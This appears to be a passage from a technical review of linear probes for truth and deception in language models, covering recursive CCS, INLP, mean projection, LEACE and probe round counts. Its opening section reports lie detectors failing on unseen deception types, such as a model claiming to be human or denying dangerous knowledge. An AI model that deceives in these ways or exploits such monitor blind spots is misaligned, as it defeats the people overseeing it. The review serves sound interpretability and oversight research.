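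### How the directions fare on unfamiliar lies

Having many accurate directions would be more useful if some of them kept working where the first one fails. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared INLP with other lie detectors on kinds of lie absent from their training data. That data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of labelled lies. The four test situations were a model pretending to have a property it lacks, such as being human; hiding that it knows the user's gender; picking a wrong answer because the context is harmful; and denying that it knows how to do something dangerous.

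The table gives the AUROC on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths, a fifth and about two thirds of the way through the model.

| Test situation | Logistic regression, early layer | INLP, early layer | Logistic regression, later layer | INLP, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Hiding the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Wrong answers in harmful contexts | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
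| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Both methods averaged 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. On a second model, Gemma-2-27B, both averaged 0.49. The information they needed was available in most cases. A reference probe trained on half of each test set averaged 0.93 on Mistral, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer had been deceptive.

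The scores around 0.14 are so far below chance that the detectors must be systematically sorting these answers the wrong way round. Reversing the sign would turn 0.14 into 0.86, but knowing to reverse it requires some labels from the new situation. CCS has the same problem of not knowing which sign means "true", but these probes have it even though they were trained with labels.

Moustafa and colleagues interpret the INLP results as evidence that the deception signal is partly distributed, so that removing directions does not eliminate it. That may be right, but they do not report the number of rounds or the accuracy after each one, so it is hard to tell from the scores how quickly the signal fades. If the INLP scores come from a classifier trained after other directions were removed, they suggest that later directions fail in the same situations as the first.

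### Does accuracy fall faster with labels?

No published work seems to compare the two loops round by round on the same activations. Roger remarks in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that logistic regression seems "about as leaky as CCS", meaning that removing its direction also leaves most of the information in place. Burns replied in a comment on the post that CCS is clearly worse than logistic regression for removal experiments, but thought even labelled probes were probably the wrong tool. Neither gave figures for a full labelled run.

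Ten labelled rounds on GloVe word vectors took accuracy from 100% almost to chance, whereas twenty label-free rounds on UnifiedQA lowered it only a little. But word vectors are very different from a language model's activations, and the GloVe classifiers had three classes, so each round may have removed more than one direction. The labelled experiments on language models gave results more like Roger's. Ying and colleagues found five accurate directions in a row, and Boxo and colleagues needed nearly 100 rounds to reach chance in two of their models. Accuracy can therefore decline slowly with labels too, although the labelled loop may still decline somewhat faster than the label-free one on the same data.

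Unlike recursive CCS, training with labels gives each classifier the right sign, at least for data like its training data, and shows when to stop the search. Once a classifier trained with labels can do no better than chance, no linear information about the labels remains. A label-free search has no such signal, because it may keep finding consistent and confident probes for some other property after the information about truth has run out.

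## Why can many perpendicular directions all be accurate when removing one can erase them?

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger tried two ways of removing information about truth from the same activations and got results that look contradictory. In the last round of recursive CCS, the twentieth probe was still accurate even though it had to be perpendicular to the previous nineteen. But when Roger projected only the mean-difference direction out of the original activations, the accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to about 50%.

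Computing the mean-difference direction requires no training. Roger averaged the normalised activations of the true statements, did the same for the false ones, and subtracted:

d = μ_true − μ_false

The two results are compatible because directions can be perpendicular to each other without being perpendicular to d. If each of the twenty directions has a small component along d, removing d makes all of them inaccurate, while removing any one of them leaves most of d in place.

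### Two clusters on a diagonal

In the comments under the post, Roger gave a simple example in which all true statements are at (1, 1) and all false ones are at (−1, −1). Here d is (2, 2), which points along the diagonal.

| Direction removed | True statements | False statements | Best accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 100% |
| First coordinate | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 100% |
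| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 100% |
| Diagonal | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% |

The two coordinate axes are perpendicular, and each classifies the statements perfectly. Removing the first leaves the second just as accurate. But both axes are at 45 degrees to the diagonal, and removing the diagonal moves every statement to the same point.

Alex Mennen, replying to Roger's post, described a version with more directions and some noise. Each activation has n coordinates, and the i-th coordinate is X + εᵢ, where X is a signal shared by all the coordinates and εᵢ is a small random error. For example, suppose X is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and n is 20. Each coordinate then has the right sign for 97.7% of statements, so the axes provide twenty perpendicular probes with the same accuracy. Projecting out the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1)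 subtracts the average coordinate from every coordinate. Coordinate i becomes εᵢ − ε̄, where ε̄ is the average error, so X cancels out and no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can recover it.

Each axis in this example is 77 degrees from the diagonal (a cosine similarity of 1/√20, or about 0.22). With 1,024 coordinates, as in UnifiedQA's activations, the angle would be 88 degrees and each axis would still be 97.7% accurate. A very accurate probe can therefore be almost perpendicular to d.

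Perpendicular probes can use the same information. In Mennen's example, all twenty probes measure the same X. The right angles between the probes therefore don't show that they are "using completely different information", as Roger's summary describes them. Burns's best guess about the result was similarly that if two clusters are well separated in a high-dimensional space, many boundaries should separate them.

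### How much separation a probe leaves behind

A standard formula makes this more precise. Suppose the true and false activations form two bell-shaped (normal) clouds, equally common and with the same covariance matrix S, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. Along a probe w, the centres of the clouds are w·d apart, and each cloud has a standard deviation of √(wᵀSw). If the threshold lies halfway between the centres, the probe makes an error when the noise carries an activation more than half the gap in the wrong direction. Its accuracy is therefore

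Φ( w·d / (2√(wᵀSw)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 97.7%.

A probe w perpendicular to d has w·d = 0, so its accuracy is 50% whatever S is. Projecting out d gives every probe the same scores as some probe perpendicular to d, so none can do better than chance. Before d is removed, a probe is accurate as long as w·d is large compared with the noise along w, and many mutually perpendicular directions can meet this condition at once.

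If the noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, a probe's accuracy depends only on its cosine c with d. Projecting out the probe removes the part of d along it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the remaining part is √(1 − c²) times the length of d. The table shows the results when the centres are 4σ apart.

| Cosine of the probe with d | Accuracy of the probe | Best accuracy after removing it |
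|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 72.6% | 97.2% |
| 0.6 | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| 0.9 | 96.4% | 80.8% |
| 0.99 | 97.6% | 61.1% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 50% |

A probe whose cosine with d is 0.6 captures 60% of the separation. Removing it leaves 80%, so the next probe can be more accurate than the first. A probe with a cosine of 0.9 is only about one percentage point less accurate than the best possible probe, but removing it still leaves a lot of information. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe points along d.

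Equal noise is too simple a model of Roger's activations, though. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions with d can't add up to more than one. With equal noise, twenty such probes could each be 90% accurate only if the centres were at least 11.5σ apart, and a probe along d would then make about one error in 200 million questions. But on the review datasets that Fry and colleagues tested, probes trained with labels got roughly one answer in twenty wrong.

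Mennen's example fits better if X itself is sometimes wrong. If X has the right sign for 92% of statements and the separate errors are tiny, each coordinate and their average are about 92% accurate, because the coordinates mostly fail on the same statements. Removing the diagonal still removes X, and a classifier then does no better than chance.

### Why a good classifier can miss the mean difference

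One reader of Roger's post asked why logistic regression or CCS doesn't find d. Roger replied that a classifier only has to sort the statements correctly, not make other classifiers fail. Mennen pointed out that in the two-point example, the first coordinate gives the same scores as the average of both coordinates, so the two probes have the same loss. A penalty on large weights would favour the average, which needs smaller weights, but Roger's penalty was mild.

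If the noise is uneven, even the most accurate linear classifier usually points in a different direction from d. The accuracy formula is highest for w = S⁻¹d, which tilts away from noisy directions. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how large this effect can be. Let t be a normally distributed signal, let a statement be true when t is positive, and let n be an unrelated quantity with the same spread. The activation is (t + n, n).

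The average of the second coordinate is the same for true and false statements, so d points along (1, 0). A probe in that direction computes t + n and is right only 75% of the time. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers t exactly, so the perfect classifier points along (1, −1), at 45 degrees to d. Projecting out the perfect classifier leaves the direction (1, 1), whose score, t + 2n, still has the right sign for 65% of statements. Projecting out the less accurate classifier, (1, 0), erases the information about truth because it leaves only n, which is unrelated to truth.

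### Mean projection

Before Roger's experiment, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed removing d in a single step as a replacement for INLP, under the name mean projection. It argued that INLP needs many rounds partly because of the classifier it uses. The direction of a wide-margin classifier, such as a support vector machine, depends only on the points at the edges of the classes, whereas a mean depends on all the points. If most of the points in each class are bunched in one part of it, projecting out the classifier's direction can leave the classes largely separate.

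Haghighatkhah and colleagues reran the experiment in which Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from GloVe word vectors. After one mean projection, a linear classifier distinguished male from female words with 50.6% accuracy, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach about the same level. With neutral words as a third class, two mean projections lowered accuracy to 34.2%, close to the one third expected by chance, and INLP took 12 rounds to reach 34.9%. A small neural network still recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection, slightly less than after INLP.

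Haghighatkhah and colleagues also tested why INLP had improved the word vectors' correlation with human similarity judgments. Removing almost any set of dimensions probably improves this score, so the later rounds of INLP need not have been removing subtler traces of gender. Mean projection alone raised the correlation only to 0.385, compared with 0.489 after 35 rounds of INLP. When 34 projections along random directions followed the mean projection, the correlation rose to 0.478 on average, and INLP's figure was within the 95% interval. Most of INLP's improvement also came after the eighth round, when gender was already hard to detect. A long removal loop can therefore change the vectors in ways that have little to do with the property it targets.

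Mean projection also has a weakness, because a few outliers can move a mean a long way. Suppose that after the projection, nine true statements score 1 along some direction and a tenth scores −9, while nine false statements score −1 and a tenth scores 9. Both averages are zero, but a threshold at zero still sorts 90% of the statements correctly. Roger acknowledged in the comments that such datasets exist and that something like a median would be safer.

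Haghighatkhah and colleagues tried to fix this with the Tukey median, a central point chosen so that any boundary through it has as many points as possible on both sides. They proved that projecting out the difference between two Tukey medians guarantees a minimum number of errors, and that no method using one projection can guarantee many more. The guarantee is weak in high dimensions. For two classes of 10,000 points each in 1,024 dimensions, it is ten errors. The Tukey median is also very slow to compute in so many dimensions, so they recommend the mean in practice.

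### Equal means and linear erasure

Nora Belrose, who had suggested the recursive search to Roger, later helped prove why removing d is enough. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) showed that all classes have the same mean activation if and only if no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. A classifier beats a constant guess here if its average loss is lower under at least one loss function that is convex in the classifier's score, such as the loss used in logistic regression. The outlier example doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A threshold gets 90% of those answers right, but the errors on the two outliers are so large that they cancel out the gain under a convex loss.

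The first half of the proof is short. Let a probe give activation x the score w·x + b.

1. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average score. This is Jensen's inequality.
2. Because the score is linear, the class's average score is the score of its mean activation.
3. If the true and false classes have the same mean, they have the same average score. A constant guess equal to that score does at least as well as the probe.

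The second half of the proof shows the converse. If the means differ, shifting the weights of the best constant guess slightly towards d lowers the logistic loss, so the constant guess is not the best linear classifier.

For a property with two values, the theorem implies that a linear edit erases the property exactly when it turns d into zero. A series of perpendicular projections does this only when d is a combination of the removed directions. Part of d therefore remains in the twentieth round of recursive CCS, unless d is a combination of the first nineteen directions. The theorem doesn't determine how accurate the next probe will be, which depends on how much of d is left and how noisy the activations are in that direction.

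*LEACE* is also the name of an editing method, which erases a property while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For two classes, the edit is

x′ = x − d · (dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

where μ is the mean of all the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. Every activation moves along d, as in mean projection, but the distance depends on its score along a different direction, Σ⁻¹d. In the example with activations (t + n, n), mean projection sets the first coordinate to zero and so deletes n from it along with t. LEACE subtracts only t and leaves (n, n). Both edits erase the property, but LEACE keeps more of everything else.

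True and false statements can have equal means over a whole collection but different means within parts of it. If true statements score 1 and false ones −1 in one dataset, and the scores are reversed in another of the same size, the overall means are equal, but a separate probe for each dataset classifies every statement correctly. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a less extreme case in hospital chest X-rays. After they used LEACE to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube, which was strongly associated with the diagnosis, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A similar check on Roger's data would remove the mean difference for all datasets together and then train a labelled probe on each one.

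### Directions that write and directions that read

LEACE uses one direction to measure a property and another to remove it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes a similar distinction for any feature that a model stores linearly. A feature has a representation vector a, which the model adds to the activation when the feature is present, and a probe vector b, whose dot product with the activation recovers the feature's value. The two vectors can point in different directions, as long as b·a is close to one and the dot product of b with the representation vectors of other features is close to zero.

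Garg and colleagues prove that the direction representing a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost perpendicular. Take three perpendicular unit vectors c, p and q. Let a = c + 3p represent the feature and b = c + 3q read it. Their dot product is 1, so b reads the feature perfectly. Both vectors have length √10, so the cosine of the angle between them is only 0.1, and the angle is about 84 degrees. In the proof, each feature has its own c, and all features share p and q. These vectors are only approximately perpendicular, which makes room for many features.

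Such large angles require long vectors. If neither a nor b is longer than γ and the probe recovers the feature almost exactly, the cosine must be at least about 1/γ². When both have length one, they must point in the same direction. The result shows what is possible, but not that real language models store truth this way. It does mean that an accurate probe can point in a different direction from the one in which a model stores the feature. If true and false statements are alike on average in all other respects, d points along a. Roger's twenty probes could then be twenty different ways of reading a single stored feature.

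### Does the drop to 50% depend on the data split?

Removing d can seem to erase more than it does if the same examples are used to compute the class means and train the new probe. Jin and colleagues warn that logistic regression is then bound to fail. The class means in the training data are exactly equal after the removal, so the theorem applies and the best weights are all zero. The probe therefore gives every statement the same score and does no better than guessing on test questions, even if a probe trained on fresh examples could still find information there. He and colleagues make the same point about audits of LEACE.

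Jin and colleagues measured the size of the problem in a simulation with 1,024 dimensions, as in UnifiedQA's activations. Every coordinate was random noise, and the label depended only on whether the first coordinate was positive, so there was exactly one direction to remove. They estimated the mean difference from one sample, projected it out, trained a new classifier on a second sample and tested it on a third. The table shows the classifier's AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing. The cosines follow from the simulation's set-up.

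| Examples used to estimate d | Approximate cosine of the estimate with the true direction | AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 0.85 | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.572 |
| True direction known | 1 | 0.499 |

Averaging over a finite sample leaves a small error in each of the 1,024 coordinates, and together these errors tilt the estimate away from the true direction. With 8,000 examples, about 40% of the true direction's length remains after projecting out the estimate. A second accurate probe can therefore appear even when the data contain only one relevant direction.

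Roger's post does not state which questions were used to compute the class means. If they were the training questions, the algebra implies that the labelled probes would fail, so their failure is little evidence about the information left in other questions. The failure of CCS is harder to dismiss because CCS doesn't train on labels, so equal class means don't force its weights to zero. But its accuracy also needs to be measured on questions that weren't used to estimate d, since any probe perpendicular to d gives true and false statements the same average score on the questions used to compute the means. The three-way split that Jin and colleagues used would resolve this by using separate questions to estimate d, train new probes and test them.

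Removing d still quite likely erases most of the linear information in Roger's data. True and false statements are probably much further apart there than in the simulation, which makes d easier to estimate. The exact figure of 50% is less reliable than the contrast with recursive CCS.

### The argument over redundancy

Roger concluded from the drop in accuracy that one direction contained all the linearly available information, so the many good directions were "not due to some 'intrinsic redundancy' of the data". Mennen objected that this was unfair because, for example, n noisy copies of a signal are redundant even though one projection erases the signal.

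Roger replied by distinguishing two kinds of redundancy. Data have high correlation redundancy if many perpendicular directions are good classifiers, and Roger agreed that this is true of both the toy examples and real datasets. High ablation redundancy means that the information is still available after any one direction is removed, and the toy examples lack this property. Roger had meant to argue against the view that redundancy makes it hopeless to look for a single direction that holds all the information.

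Mennen answered that the second kind is a sign of nonlinearity in the feature rather than redundancy. For example, if x and y are independent normal variables and the feature is x² + y², removing x leaves y, which is exactly as informative as x was. But x and y are not copies of each other, because each contributes its own part of the feature.

The same thing can happen with a yes-no label. Suppose a statement counts as true when x² + y² is above its median. The rule "true if x is greater than 1.18" is right for 62% of statements, and after removing x, the same rule applied to y is also right for 62%. The class means were equal even before x was removed, so here too a linear rule can beat chance on accuracy without beating a constant guess on any convex loss.

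Roger accepted that only nonlinear features can have high ablation redundancy, but thought CCS and logistic regression missed d because truth was nonlinear in some regular way. Mennen disagreed, saying that leaving the information in place isn't a failure of CCS, because CCS isn't trained to remove it. The two-point example supports Mennen, since everything in it is linear and a perfectly trained probe can still point along one coordinate.

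Another commenter suspected that the result came from linear algebra, not from language models, and tested this with artificial data. Two coordinates each predicted the label, with different and uneven distributions. Linear classifiers were reasonably accurate before the difference in means was removed, but not afterwards. Roger agreed that the effect wasn't specific to neural networks. Removing one direction is always enough to equalise two means, so a drop to chance accuracy is almost no evidence of how many copies of the information there were. Roger is still right that the direction CCS finds is a poor choice for removing truth from a model.

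The drop also doesn't show that there "really is just functionally one truth-like feature", as Burns concluded. Suppose one coordinate records what a model believes and another what people would say, each as 1 or −1. Both match the true answer on 90% of questions, and their errors are independent. The mean difference again lies along the diagonal. Removing it leaves only the difference between the two coordinates, which is unrelated to the true answer, so a truth probe's accuracy drops to 50%. But the model had two features, and the remaining direction still shows where they disagree.

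Burns also suggested finding d without labels by using the CCS answers to sort the statements into two groups, then taking the difference between the groups' means. Nobody in the discussion reported trying this, but it works well in the equal-noise model. With centres 4σ apart, a probe that has a cosine of 0.6 with d produces groups whose mean difference has a cosine of 0.98 with d. Removing that direction leaves a best accuracy of 64%, compared with 94.5% after removing the original probe. Real activations have uneven noise, which could pull the new direction away from d.

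A better estimate of d would help erase truth but might not help identify a model's beliefs. In the two-feature example, a probe that uses only the belief coordinate sorts the statements into groups whose mean difference points along (1, 0.64). This new direction is closer to d than the probe's direction because it also includes what people would say.

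## Does the number of rounds measure anything about the model?

A removal loop counts how many perpendicular probes in a row are accurate, but this count may differ from the number of dimensions the concept occupies in the activations. In Mennen's noisy-copies example, a single signal yields twenty accurate perpendicular probes. Two papers on video models nevertheless interpreted the count as a number of dimensions in 2026. Jin and colleagues then proved that a change of coordinates can alter the count even when it neither adds nor removes information.

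### Dozens of dimensions, or two or three

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied how video models represent motion, mainly using V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict the activations of hidden parts of a video. They made 392 short clips of a ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. They also used IntPhys, a benchmark of videos showing physically possible events or impossible ones, such as an object vanishing.

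One study ran a loop much like INLP until the probe's accuracy was close to chance, and used the number of rounds as the dimension of the representation. This gave about 20 dimensions for telling possible from impossible videos, and 40–50 for the direction of motion, rising to 80 near the output. The study concluded that the models do not store compact physical variables the way a physics engine would.

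The paper gives two versions of the stopping rule. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the probe explains.

| Property | Rule in the description of the method | Rule beside the chart of counts |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of motion | R² below 0.1, or average error above 80° | R² below 0.3 |
| Speed | R² below 0.05, or error above 90% of a random baseline's | R² below 0.1 |
| Possible or impossible | Accuracy below 55%, or AUROC below 0.55 | Accuracy below 55% |

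The counts also vary by layer. For possible versus impossible, a table lists 5–15 dimensions, not 20, in most layers where the probe works. For the direction of motion, it lists between 14 and 136, then exactly 400 in each of the last four layers. That looks like a limit on the number of rounds. If each clip supplies one averaged activation, 392 clips can span at most 392 dimensions, so some of those 400 directions cannot have come from the data.

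Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, ran a similar loop on IntPhys with a different model, VideoMAE, and needed far fewer rounds. Accuracy fell from 70.1% to near chance within two or three rounds, though Alam gave no numerical cutoff for "near chance". Alam concluded that two or three directions dominate the model's representation of physical plausibility. However, the probe started only about 20 percentage points above chance, whereas the probes that Joseph and colleagues trained on the same task reached about 85–95% accuracy.

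### One signal, one or two rounds

Jin and colleagues, writing partly in response to the video results, distinguish the round count from two other quantities that people might mean by the dimension of a concept. The *sufficient dimension* is the smallest number of linear scores that together hold all the information the activation contains about the label. The *minimum erasure rank* (they call it the guarding rank) is the smallest number of independent directions in which a linear edit must change the activations to make the label unpredictable.

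Their example generalises the two-number activation from the discussion of mean differences. Let S be a signal and N unrelated noise, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The label L is 1 when S is positive and −1 when it is negative. The activation is

x = (S + aN, N)

where a sets how much noise leaks into the first coordinate. Changing a loses nothing, because subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first always recovers S. Any linear probe for one value of a has a counterpart for every other value that gives the same scores.

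| Quantity | a = 0 | Any other a |
|---|---|---|
| Round count | 1 | 2 |
| Sufficient dimension | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum erasure rank | 1 | 1 |

The sufficient dimension is 1 because the single score S settles the label. The minimum erasure rank is 1 because setting the first coordinate to zero leaves only N. To see why the loop can take two rounds, suppose that each probe is a least-squares fit. Its weights are then w = C⁻¹g, where C is the covariance matrix of the activation and g lists the covariance of each coordinate with the label:

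C = [[1 + a², a], [a, 1]]

g = (c, 0), with c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

The second entry of g is zero because N is unrelated to the label. Multiplying out gives w = c(1, −a), a perfect classifier whose score is proportional to S + aN − aN = S.

Projecting it out leaves the perpendicular direction (a, 1), whose score is

a(S + aN) + N = aS + (1 + a²)N

Unless a is zero, this score still contains some of the signal. The share of the label's variance that it explains is

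R² = (2/π) · a² / (a² + (1 + a²)²)

At a = 1 this is 0.637 × 1/5, or about 0.13, compared with 0.637 before the removal. A second round removes the only direction left in the two-dimensional space. The count of two therefore reflects the width of the activation rather than the dimension of the concept.

The theorem assumes a loop that stops only when nothing at all is left. A practical cutoff may miss a small remainder, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. Working out the accuracy of the second probe shows how the count depends on both the mixing and the cutoff:

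| a | R² after one removal | Accuracy of the second probe | Rounds with at least 55% accuracy | Rounds with at least 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 53% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.033 | 57% | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.088 | 62% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 65% | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 56% | 2 | 1 |

### Counts larger than the space

Jin and colleagues also tested the procedure that Joseph and colleagues used, with the same optimiser settings and the stricter of the two stopping rules. The activation now had four dimensions, two for the sine and cosine of the signal angle and two for noise. With 4,000 samples, all 20 runs without mixing accepted exactly one round, as did all 20 with weak mixing (a = 0.25). For every tested value of a from 0.5 upwards, all 20 runs accepted at least two rounds.

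Many runs went much further. At a = 1, the average was 5.75 rounds, and two runs were still going when they reached the limit of eight. A probe for an angle has two outputs, so each round nominally removes two directions. If the number of rounds measured dimension, this average would imply more than eleven dimensions in a four-dimensional space.

The excess probably comes from how the loop removes directions. A new probe can have a stray component along a direction that an earlier round removed, for example because of its random starting weights. Suppose the first round has removed the first of two coordinates, so that every activation has the form (0, t), and the next probe has weights (1, 1). Projecting out that probe turns (0, t) into (−t/2, t/2). This moves part of the signal t back into the empty coordinate, and later probes can keep detecting it for many rounds. Recursive CCS prevents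 this by making each new direction perpendicular to all earlier ones before projecting it out.

In another simulation, the directions were exactly perpendicular, but the number of rounds still changed with the coordinates. The activation had eight dimensions and the target consisted of two numbers, so the sufficient dimension and the minimum erasure rank were both two. The loop removed one direction per round until no linear relation to the target remained, which took two rounds in the original coordinates. Jin and colleagues then stretched the space unevenly, by three times as much in one direction as in another. After that, the loop took eight rounds for all 50 random orientations of the stretch, and greater stretching gave the same result.

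The effect also appears in a real model, though there it is a matter of degree. Jin and colleagues took V-JEPA 2 activations for photographs and trained probes to tell whether a hand was touching an object. They stretched the activations by up to ten to one, removed ten directions, converted the result back to the original coordinates and trained a new classifier. That classifier's average AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.665 when they removed the directions without stretching. Before any removal, the average was 0.822 in both cases. Rotating the activations made no difference, because a rotation preserves angles.

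Joseph and colleagues also report a result that none of this refutes. They changed activations along the probe directions and checked whether a separately trained probe then read a different direction of motion. With one to five probes, its reading stayed more than 50° from the target, while with 20 it came within 12°. Jin and colleagues accept this as evidence about how to change what a probe reads in the model's own coordinates. But it does not establish 20 separate components. If many coordinates hold copies of one signal, the reading of a probe that averages over them will hardly change when only one of them does.

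### A count that survives a change of coordinates

The round count changes because "perpendicular" depends on the coordinates. Jin and colleagues prove that it stays the same if the meaning of perpendicular changes along with the data. Choose a matrix G, and call two probes w and v perpendicular when wᵀGv = 0. (With G equal to the identity matrix, this is the ordinary dot product.) If an invertible matrix A turns each activation, written as a row, from x into xA, then a probe w needs the weights A⁻¹w to give the same scores. Replacing G by AᵀGA preserves the relation between any two probes:

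(A⁻¹w)ᵀ(AᵀGA)(A⁻¹v) = wᵀGv

Every round then gives the same scores in both coordinate systems, so the loop stops after the same number of rounds. The theorem also requires any penalty on large weights to change in the same way, and the fitting method to always pick matching probes.

The covariance matrix of the activations is a natural choice for G, since it changes in this way by itself. Two probes are then perpendicular when their scores are uncorrelated. In the example with S and N, the only scores uncorrelated with S are multiples of N, so the loop stops after one round whatever the value of a. The eight-dimensional loop took two rounds in every trial. LEACE uses the covariance in a related way, to whiten the activations, which gives them equal spread in every direction. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) notes that LEACE's projection is generally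 not perpendicular in the original coordinates.

This stable count is not very informative about a yes-no concept, however. A least-squares probe has weights w = C⁻¹g, so any probe v whose scores are uncorrelated with it satisfies

0 = vᵀCw = vᵀCC⁻¹g = vᵀg

The last expression is the covariance between v's score and the label. The loop therefore stops after one round whenever the fit is exact, whether the model has one truth-like feature or fifty. Jin and colleagues also caution that the covariance is only one of many choices that make the count stable, and that there is no special reason to think it captures meaning.

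### What this implies for recursive CCS

Jin and colleagues do not discuss CCS, so applying their result to it is an inference. The inference seems safe because recursive CCS uses the ordinary dot product to decide which directions are perpendicular. Its twenty directions are perpendicular in one set of coordinates, and those coordinates depend partly on how the researcher normalised the activations.

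Subtracting an average from the activations does not change the angle between two probes, but rescaling them can. For example, probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If a researcher divides the second coordinate of every activation by three, the probes need weights of (1, 3) and (1, −3) to keep the same scores. Their dot product is now −8, so they are no longer perpendicular, and the search could not return both classifiers in separate rounds.

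In the original work, Burns and colleagues treated scaling as optional. The paper describes scaling each coordinate separately, but according to *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list of errors in the code, the released program adjusted the length of the vectors instead. One version of the code left out this scaling by default, according to the same list. Dividing each coordinate by its own spread would change the angles, while dividing all activations by one common number would not.

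In principle, a change of coordinates can raise the number of accurate perpendicular directions to the width of the activations. Given one accurate probe w on UnifiedQA's 1,024-number activations, we can make 1,024 slightly different probes by adding a tiny amount to a different weight each time. They all have almost the same accuracy as w, and in general none is a combination of the others. If we use their 1,024 scores as the new coordinates, each coordinate axis is an accurate probe, and the axes are perpendicular by definition. The change of coordinates is invertible, so the activations contain the same information as before.

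Nobody would choose such extreme coordinates by accident. The coordinates a model is trained in are less arbitrary, because training methods such as weight decay depend on them and researchers usually measure the size of an edit in them. Studying angles in these coordinates is reasonable if the coordinates are stated as part of the result. The twenty accurate directions in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* are then a fact about UnifiedQA, its normalised activations and the search procedure together. Rerunning the search on whitened activations would show how much the result depends on the coordinates, and would be close to the search for decorrelated features that Burns proposed.

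Unlike the video counts, Roger's twenty is only a lower limit, because the search ended while the probes were still accurate.

### Width, sample size, regularisation and stopping rules

Even in fixed coordinates, the count depends on several choices that have little to do with the concept. One is the width of the activations, which made it hard to compare Boxo and colleagues' deception counts across models. Alam's activations had 768 dimensions, but Alam compressed them to 64 before fitting probes because there were only 216 training videos. If the loop ran on the compressed data, it could not have found more than 64 directions.

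Small samples can add rounds, just as they can leave signal behind after a mean projection. In the four-dimensional test with no mixing, the second probe passed in 45% of runs with 500 samples and in none with 1,000 or 4,000. But with mixing at a = 1, fewer samples lowered the average count, from 5.75 rounds at 4,000 samples to 1.85 at 500. Subtracting a few rounds therefore cannot correct for a small sample. Burns and colleagues drew at most 1,000 examples from each dataset and trained on 60% of them, using several wordings of each. Roger recommended more data or stronger regularisation for future work.

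Regularisation, the penalty on large weights, changes the direction that each round removes. In the example with S and N, a penalty of strength λ changes the fitted direction from (1, −a) to (1 + λ, −a). As λ grows, this approaches the mean-difference direction, (1, 0), and removing that direction erases the label. At a = 1, the R² left after one round falls from 0.127 with no penalty to 0.064 with λ = 1 and 0.004 with λ = 10. A strongly regularised loop could therefore stop after one round where an unregularised loop continues. Rescaling the activations also changes the penalty's effect, even if it preserves all angles, because larger activations need smaller weights to produce the same scores. According to the list of bugs, scaling "matters a lot" with even slight regularisation.

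The two rules that Joseph and colleagues give for the direction of motion show how much the cutoff can matter. In the four-dimensional test at a = 1, the second probe's average R² was 0.195, which passes a cutoff of 0.1 but not one of 0.3. The 0.3 cutoff would probably have ended most runs after one round.

Methods without a removal loop can also give different numbers of dimensions. Cho and colleagues found that their classifiers did best with two to eight dimensions, but they also report that comparing an activation with the average correct and average incorrect activations is enough to detect errors. They say that only one of their methods, distributed alignment search, puts a limit on the number of dimensions. This method looks for a subspace by editing activations and checking the effect on the model's output.

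## Does the model use the directions that the search finds?

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it. The later layers may not use the information, or may read it along another direction. To test this, researchers change the activations while the model is running and check whether its output changes. If only a few of Roger's twenty directions affected the model's answers, that would be one reason to prefer them to the rest.

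Suppose the later layers compute u·x from an activation x, and the model answers yes if the result is positive. If a probe's direction w is perpendicular to u, projecting w out of x leaves u·x unchanged, however accurate the probe was. In the earlier two-point example, true statements are at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1). Suppose the later layers use only the first coordinate, so u = (1, 0).

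| Direction removed | Can a new probe still read truth? | The model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | Yes, from the second | Lost |
| Second coordinate | Yes, from the first | Unchanged |
| Diagonal | No | Lost |

Probes on the two coordinates are equally accurate, but the model uses only one coordinate. Similarly, if a model used a single direction for truth, Roger's twenty perpendicular probes could not all overlap strongly with it. Real models are nonlinear and may use many directions for truth, so only an experiment can show which ones they use.

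### Erasing grammar from BERT

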